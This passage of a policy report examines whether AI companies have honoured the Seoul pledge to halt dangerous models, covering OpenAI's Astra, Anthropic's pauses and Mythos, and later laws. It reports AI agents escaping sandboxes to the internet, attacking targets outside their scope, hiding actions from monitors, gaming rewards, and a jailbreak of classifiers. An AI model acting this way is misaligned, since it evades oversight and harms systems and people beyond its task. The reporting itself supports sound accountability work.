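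Based on later testing, OpenAI also believed that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But the models in that incident were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Companies will often have to remove a product's safeguards to test for dangerous capabilities, so good safeguards on the product do little to make the tests safe.

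OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as at release. OpenAI described its new training controls in some detail, but its statement that the safeguards were sufficient covered only the release.

The April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* anticipated some of this. Its author worried about the thresholds, "especially for cyber", and thought OpenAI's ideas for safeguards against misaligned models were inadequate. The framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so nobody can use it to show whether the Astra decision was right.

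The release began on 3 September, two days after Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that only selected customers had access at first. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

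### Who approved it, and who checked

In its three posts about Astra, OpenAI did not say who approved the release. Under its framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its safety committee can review them. OpenAI did not say in the posts whether the group recommended the release or whether the committee reviewed it. The company has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the advice it received.

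On 7 August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was one of the testers, and its results came out on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. They were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity screening was switched off in these simulations.

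This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was "far more likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol" to stay within its authorised scope, but both could be true. The institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it attempts. The institute also used different tasks and removed a safeguard that customers' versions have. Still, the results suggest that the case for releasing Astra depended more on screening and monitoring than on the model itself staying within scope.

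The institute's findings cast doubt on part of OpenAI's evidence, but they do not contradict the Critical rating or show that the full set of safeguards was inadequate. To show that the safeguards were inadequate, outsiders would have to test the released version with every safeguard on and then decide how much risk was acceptable, which OpenAI has never stated.

### The pause of late September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that training run and decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents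 in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

This eleven-day stop was much broader than the one in August, which had exempted Astra work that met the new security requirements. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The reference to internal use suggests that customers could use Astra throughout the pause.

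OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access. It had also directed teams of its own AI agents to try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. Before training resumed, OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents.

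OpenAI concluded from this exercise, as quoted by The Tribune, that it had found no way to get online that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. That may be a reasonable standard for restarting research, since no network is perfectly secure. But OpenAI chose the standard and ran the tests itself, and it announced the result after it had resumed the research.

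The outside evidence on OpenAI's internal security is mixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a review it began after the July incident.

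The September incident also makes the restart of 28 August look less secure, because OpenAI had to stop again only three weeks after deciding that its new requirements were good enough to resume. Ten days before the restart, OpenAI had described new network controls, designed so that one compromised system would not be enough to reach the internet, but it had only started to introduce some of them at that point. The model that got out in September may have had nothing to do with the large run.

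### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal.

A failed alignment test is relevant to OpenAI's thresholds because its framework lists a model's reliable obedience to instructions among the safeguards that can make a dangerous capability acceptable. OpenAI gave this obedience as one of its main reasons for releasing the original Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also at the Critical level, which seems likely for a successor, OpenAI held back a Critical model because one of its most important safeguards had failed. That would be very close to what the pledge requires for deployment. However,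 the reported reason for holding the model back was the test result, not its rating.

Three months after OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical in Astra, it released a second model at that level, GPT-6 Cyber, which is meant to find and exploit security flaws. The model went to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026), and OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security testing. OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, so that people could fix the flaws.

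Training GPT-6 Cyber to refuse such work would defeat its purpose, so the main safeguard has to be careful control over who uses it. The framework allows this as "trust-based access". This is also consistent with the Seoul text, which doesn't rule out any capability that a company can adequately contain. But it means that Critical, which once looked like the point where OpenAI would stop, is now a level at which OpenAI releases models under special conditions.

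### Which of these events counts as a halt?

The table applies the four conditions for an invocation of the halt pledge to OpenAI's decisions.

| Event in 2026 | Main cause | Threshold met, or not ruled out? | Safeguards judged insufficient? | Stopped? | Reason given? | Invocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week RL pause, announced 18 August | Incident | Unclear | Yes | Some training | Yes | No |
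| Pause of some Astra work from 7 August | Threshold | Yes | Yes, for that work | Some work | Yes | Partial |
| Hold on largest RL run until 28 August | Incident and threshold | Probably | Yes | One run | Yes | Partial |
| Release of Astra from 3 September | None | Yes | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Incident | Yes for Astra, but this was not the trigger | Yes | Most internal work | Yes | No |
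| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Failed alignment test | Probably | Yes, by press accounts | Release | By press accounts | Possible |

The September pause is the hardest to classify. Astra was almost certainly among OpenAI's "most capable models" and had already reached Critical, so the pause arguably meets all four conditions. It is better not to count it, because an invocation is a stop prompted by a threshold, and OpenAI would presumably have reacted the same way if a model it had rated High had escaped. Someone who cares only whether a company stops when its safeguards fail could reasonably disagree, and would find September a stronger example than August.

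OpenAI paused in August for the kind of reason the pledge covers, but the pause was too limited to fully count as the pledged halt. The pledge is not to develop or deploy a model "at all", and OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new requirements. This is closer to the residual-risk rule, under which a company may continue only where it judges the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI broadly did what a company should do under the Commitments if it expects to find adequate safeguards.

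The events of August therefore provide little evidence about what OpenAI would do if it couldn't find sufficient safeguards. It went from "cannot rule out" to declaring its safeguards sufficient in 25 days, a delay that a company can absorb even if it is expensive. A better test would be a model that OpenAI couldn't make acceptably safe for a year, while competitors released similar ones. GPT-6.1 Astra might have become such a test, but OpenAI already had the original Astra to sell.

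### No mention of Seoul

OpenAI did not mention the Seoul Commitments in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, or in its May 2026 announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework.

A decision can count as invoking the pledge even if the company doesn't mention Seoul, since what matters is why the company stopped. But the lack of any reference to Seoul makes it hard to credit the pledge with any of these decisions. OpenAI presented its response to Astra as following its own framework, which it first published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

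OpenAI came closest to repeating the pledge in September, when it promised to respond to unacceptable risks by "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. It called this a "commitment" and wrote that it had already acted on it with the RL pause after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could keep this promise by slowing down, which would not satisfy the pledge it signed in Seoul.

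## Has any other company stopped because of the pledge?

None of the best-known pauses, delays and restricted releases at other companies meets all four conditions for invoking the pledge. Usually, when a company finds that a model has met a threshold, or cannot rule it out, it adds safeguards and releases the model instead of stopping, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Adding safeguards and releasing

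The releases of 2025 that followed inconclusive tests for biological weapons risk fit this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts them among the year's notable developments and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies. All three reported tighter security, more deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It did rule out the need for anything stricter. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that it could not show to be well short of a threshold. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it expected that a model in the near future might, so it began preparing them early, according to its *Activating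 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The safeguards against misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways past the classifiers, and planned to use examples of each new method to train a better version. It mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to answer a long series of dangerous questions. It did not try to block every narrower jailbreak, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

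Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the weights are so large. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying one terabyte at one megabyte a second would need about eleven and a half days. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

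Anthropic followed paragraph IV of the Commitments. It could not rule out that the model had met a threshold, so it applied mitigations and went ahead because it considered them adequate. The pledge to halt therefore did not apply. The prospect of a halt may still have helped, because a company that would have to hold back an unprotected model has a good reason to build the protection early.

But the safeguards have to be as good as the company thinks. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, which would be about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. These attacks were prompt injections, which differ from requests for help with a weapon, so the result does not show that Opus 4 was too dangerous to release. It is a reason to want an estimate of the remaining risk, which Anthropic's announcement did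 not include.

### The candidates

Five events in 2026 look more like a real stop. The table applies the test to each of them.

| Event | Company's stated reason | Threshold met, or not ruled out? | Safeguards judged insufficient? | What stopped? | Invocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No threshold for this danger | By implication, for a general release | General release | No |
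| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | A US government order | None cited | No | All access | No |
| Anthropic's pauses, July and August | Unauthorised actions by its models | Probably, but this was not the trigger | Yes | Some training and testing | No |
| Meta's delay of Muse, before September | Privacy and security | None cited | Yes | Launch | No |
| Restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Need for a "phased approach" | Unclear | By implication, for a general release | General release | No |

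### Mythos Preview and the missing threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few partners working on cyber defence. During testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. In its system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that the same skills could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

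The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview is the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a company initially withheld from the public altogether. He thinks Anthropic had much better grounds than OpenAI, because it had seen what Mythos Preview could do to widely used software, while OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that its decision, which looks like a halt to deployment, "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model's hacking ability could not have met one.

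Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was low for the dangers that do have thresholds. It was unsure whether the model could significantly help people make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied classifiers and access controls, as it had with Opus 4. It thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even after a general release. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

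Anthropic therefore gave up general sales of its most capable model because of a danger it had never promised to stop for. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company can be more cautious than its framework requires. It is also a sign that the framework has a serious gap, since another company with the same framework could release a similar model to everyone without breaking a promise.

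Even with a cyber threshold, this might not have counted as invoking the pledge. Anthropic considered the model safe enough for vetted partners, so restricting access was a mitigation that worked. It also carried out its first 24-hour review of this kind before making an early version widely available to its own staff. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

### A stop that the government ordered

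On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

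The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company believed that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

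Some evidence supported Anthropic's position. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. It had also designed Fable 5's classifiers with a wide safety margin, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only this margin, and Anthropic thought the Amazon researchers had done this.

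The suspension was more complete than any of the voluntary stops, but Anthropic did not invoke the pledge. It thought its safeguards were good enough and stopped because it was legally required to. The government's reasoning was closer to the pledge. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release. Fable returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

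Anthropic based part of its defence on marginal risk, which the pledge does not mention. The company described the risks of Fable 5 as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

The same comparison appears in a scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak gets a low score for "capability gain" if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, offer the same help. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily someone could find the technique. Anthropic promised to start mitigating the worst jailbreaks immediately, but its outline included no score at which a company would withdraw a model.

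### Anthropic's pauses in training and testing

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company disclosed what it had stopped as a result:

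- It paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.
- It briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests of those models.
- It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of training tasks) for several weeks.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compared these stops with the ones OpenAI had already announced.

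Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models had been told at first that their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away later evidence that they were on the real internet. They were also willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. Anthropic had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. During the pause it built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, the cybersecurity tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

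Pausing particular environments may have been a better response than it sounds, because flawed tasks can teach a model bad habits. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is only suggestive, since Anthropic picked the environments for their flaws and another AI model simulated the results of every action.

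Anthropic stopped some of its work because its safeguards were not good enough, and said so. The only doubt is whether its sabotage threshold applied to the unreleased models. It probably did, because Anthropic had already decided that the threshold applied to Mythos Preview.

It is still better not to count these pauses because, like OpenAI's pause in September, they were responses to incidents and not to a threshold being reached. Anthropic also stopped only certain tasks and tests, not all development or deployment of a model.

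### Muse and Gemini 4 Argon

Meta's delay is the weakest of the candidates. Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had held Muse back for several months. Muse is a consumer product, an AI agent that connects to services such as Gmail, PayPal and Ticketmaster, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as an advanced AI model. In Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, Zuckerberg says he wanted to get privacy and security right and make Muse "a better product for people".

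Those are good reasons to delay software that can read people's email and connect to their payment accounts. But Meta's framework is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Zuckerberg did not say that Muse had reached a threshold for any of them.

Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, he thinks a company that believes its model is unsafe should delay or halt it without waiting for competitors to agree. That is nearly what Meta promised in Seoul, though in April Meta had removed the instruction to "stop development" from its framework. Holding back a consumer product for a few months while it improves is much easier than shelving a model that no available safeguard can make safe.

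A harder test for Meta would be a model whose weights it plans to publish, because it could never recall them once they were out. In August it announced the release of one such model, Muse Glimmer, and planned to publish a version of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. If Meta withheld the weights of a model that failed those criteria for that reason, it would be a much stronger candidate than Muse for a case of a company stopping because of the pledge.

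Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and initially gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, whose feedback it planned to use to strengthen the safeguards. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that "[s]afely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, with no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Google would expand access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

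It is unclear whether Argon had reached one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The restrictions do not show that it had, because Google DeepMind (2025) also applies mitigations to models that have not yet reached a threshold. Even if Argon had reached one, Google evidently considered it safe enough for vetted experts, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This could lead to a stronger case than the five events in the table, none of which involved a company publicly declaring that it had met a threshold. But to invoke the pledge, Anthropic would also have to find its safeguards inadequate and stop for that reason, and its current policy makes any duty to delay depend partly on its competitors.

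### Would anyone notice an invocation?

A journalist has held a company to its Seoul promises, but over a missing document rather than a failure to halt. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". It is much easier to see that a document is missing than that a company should have stopped a training run.

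Companies may also keep the pledge without mentioning it. Anthropic did not mention Seoul when it announced the safeguards for Opus 4, in its two posts about the suspension of Fable 5, or in its August account of the pauses. It cited its own policy to explain the Opus 4 decision, which is natural because the Commitments ask each company to write and follow its own framework.

At more than half the signatories, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had stopped because of the pledge. In December 2025, eleven of the twenty had not published a capability threshold, including the eight without a framework for severe risks. If Mistral or Samsung shelved a model as too dangerous, nobody outside the company could compare the model with a published limit.

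A halt could also stay private for months. In its August post, Anthropic described two internal stops from earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was gaming its rewards, partly by writing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Neither stop was related to a threshold, but a company could be just as slow to disclose a halt that was, because the Commitments set no deadline for reporting.

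Outsiders may not know about every halt. If, to use invented numbers, two companies had halted models privately and each halt had a 40% chance of becoming public by now, there would be a 36% chance that outsiders had heard of neither (0.6 × 0.6). The real chance of a halt becoming public may be higher than 40%, because a company can use one to show that it takes safety seriously or to argue for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised their pauses in 2026, though by then their models' unauthorised actions were already public.

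A company may also fail to notice that it should stop. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had reported a similar problem with Mythos Preview, when it found late in testing that earlier oversights could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. A company that makes this kind of mistake could release a model above its threshold while believing it had kept the pledge.

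## Who can hold a company to the pledge?

Nobody has the power to enforce the halt pledge itself. In AGORA's copy, the companies call their promises "voluntary commitments", and the text names no monitor, complaint procedure or penalty. Its second outcome is that the companies "are accountable", but under that heading they promise to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks". Home governments may advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, but they have no role in judging whether a company has kept the pledge.

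Other laws might apply indirectly to a broken pledge. For instance, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised its pledge while ignoring it. But the company could reply that the Commitments always allowed its approach to "evolve".

### What the host governments did next

The British government at first planned to turn the Commitments into law. It promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" in its *Government response on cyber security for AI*. The legislation was to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul and strengthen the AI Safety Institute's role.

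Parliament has not passed that legislation. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME reports that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

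The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has done most of the practical follow-up, testing models and discussing safety frameworks with the companies. Its findings can embarrass a company, as they might have done with Astra, but the institute can't order a company to stop.

Ministers have also avoided judging individual companies. In July 2025, the government was asked in a parliamentary question what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that "[w]e expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She mentioned the institute's talks with developers and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether Google had complied.

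According to the UK government, South Korea's science minister said at the launch that he hoped the companies would continue talking with governments and build networks with the AI Safety Institute. South Korea has since passed the AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks, but it does not make the halt pledge legally binding.

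### The accusation against Google

The clearest public accusation that a signatory broke the Commitments is PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group organised the letter, which came out on 29 August 2025 with the signatures of 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. It now has 63 signatures.

The letter was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released on 25 March without a report on its safety tests. Google published a short model card 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with details of evaluations, including the finding that the model's improvements in areas such as hacking were "significant" but not yet dangerous. Google wrote that it had used "third-party external testers" but did not name them, and when journalists asked, it would not confirm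 that governments had tested the model.

The parliamentarians called this a "failure to honour" the Commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They based the accusation mainly on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models. They also cited the promises to be publicly transparent and to assess risks before deployment.

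Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside testers. It also disclosed that it had given the UK institute the model only after releasing it.

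Google had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March version "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch in April that the company released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But Google had already offered the March version to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense."

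The accusation is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how governments are involved. Refusing to say whether a government tested a model is hard to reconcile with that promise, and Google took five months to answer. But the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require companies to name their testers, so Google could argue that it had complied late. The institute's late access matters more for safety, because its findings could no longer influence the release. But the late access is even harder to call a breach, because paragraph I requires companies only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

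The parliamentarians asked Google for a clear definition of deployment, a timetable for publishing safety reports, and the names of the outside testers for each release, with the dates of their tests. None of this concerned the halt pledge. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had met a threshold or that its safeguards had failed, and they did not ask Google to withdraw it. Google could ignore the requests without penalty, and no official body had to decide who was right.

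The British parliamentarians were also pressing a company whose home government, as the Commitments define it, is the US government. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London, but that it was concerned about other companies too. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, adds that OpenAI had declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". If OpenAI was right, the Commitments did not apply to GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

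Accusing a company of failing to halt would be much harder. The accuser would need the company's test results, its estimate of how well its safeguards worked, and some idea of which other safeguards it could have tried.

### How well companies kept an earlier set of promises

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from the eight commitments that the White House collected from them in 2023 and 2024. These covered subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and labels for AI-generated content, but none was a promise to halt. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

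The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on content labels, partly because those that make no images or sound got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Nobody scored above 66.7%, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

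Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul Commitments. Their scores average 63%, against 35% for the other six.

| Seoul signatory | Score on the White House commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Inflection AI | 36.7% |

The researchers gave points only for public evidence, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose this scored zero for it, even though it may have had good security reasons not to. But the scoring was generous to companies whose behaviour was contradictory. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety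 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The results show more clearly which kinds of promises companies visibly keep. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because reporting them also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The halt pledge would require a company to give up far more than either of these, and outsiders would find it harder to check.

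The researchers blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the White House commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. They recommend more precise wording, promises that fit each company's business, and a public report, perhaps after six months, on what each company has done. They also want these reports to show whether each promise changed a company's behaviour. The Seoul text improved on the White House's by requiring a framework by a fixed date, though not every signatory produced one. It did not require companies to report whether they had followed their frameworks.

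### Which later instruments contain a duty to stop?

A law or code can forbid a company to go ahead with a dangerous model, or it can require the company to publish a framework and follow it. Under the second approach, the company has a legal duty to stop only if its own framework includes a duty to stop.

| Instrument | What it asks of a company | Duty to stop? | Who can act on a breach? | Status in December 2026 |
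|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | Not to develop or deploy if risks cannot be kept below its thresholds | Yes | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | To "only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable | Yes | European Commission, through the AI Act | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the Act |
| California's SB 53 | To publish a framework and comply with it | Only if its framework has one | State attorney general | In force |
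| New York's RAISE Act | To publish a framework and follow it | Only if its framework has one | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | To adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None reported | Nobody | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

### The European code

The EU's code is the closest to the halt pledge. Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, they must take measures before proceeding, including adding safeguards, repeating the risk assessment and, "as necessary", restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

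Besides covering use, the code is stricter than the Seoul text. Companies must include a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for users who get around the safeguards. Before releasing a model, a company must also justify in detail to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the company in the earlier invented example had a limit of 1% and an estimate of 0.9%, it would meet the Seoul commitments, but under the code it would have to explain why a margin of 0.1 percentage points was enough.

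The code shares one of the pledge's weaknesses, because the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Under the code, however, an authority reads the company's explanation and has some power to respond.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can prove their compliance with the AI Act in another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have agreed to its safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta is not among the nine, but its most advanced models still have to comply with the Act if it offers them in the EU.

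The Act gives the Commission the strongest power of any authority discussed here. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

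Article 93 also lets the Commission begin a formal dialogue with a provider if it is concerned about a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. In principle, a company could offer to hold back a model until a particular safeguard worked, and the Commission could make that halt pledge enforceable.

However, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall covers models on the European market. It would be much harder to use against a company that trained a dangerous model in California and kept it in-house. The Seoul pledge forbids this if the risk exceeds the threshold even without a release.

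### California, New York and Illinois

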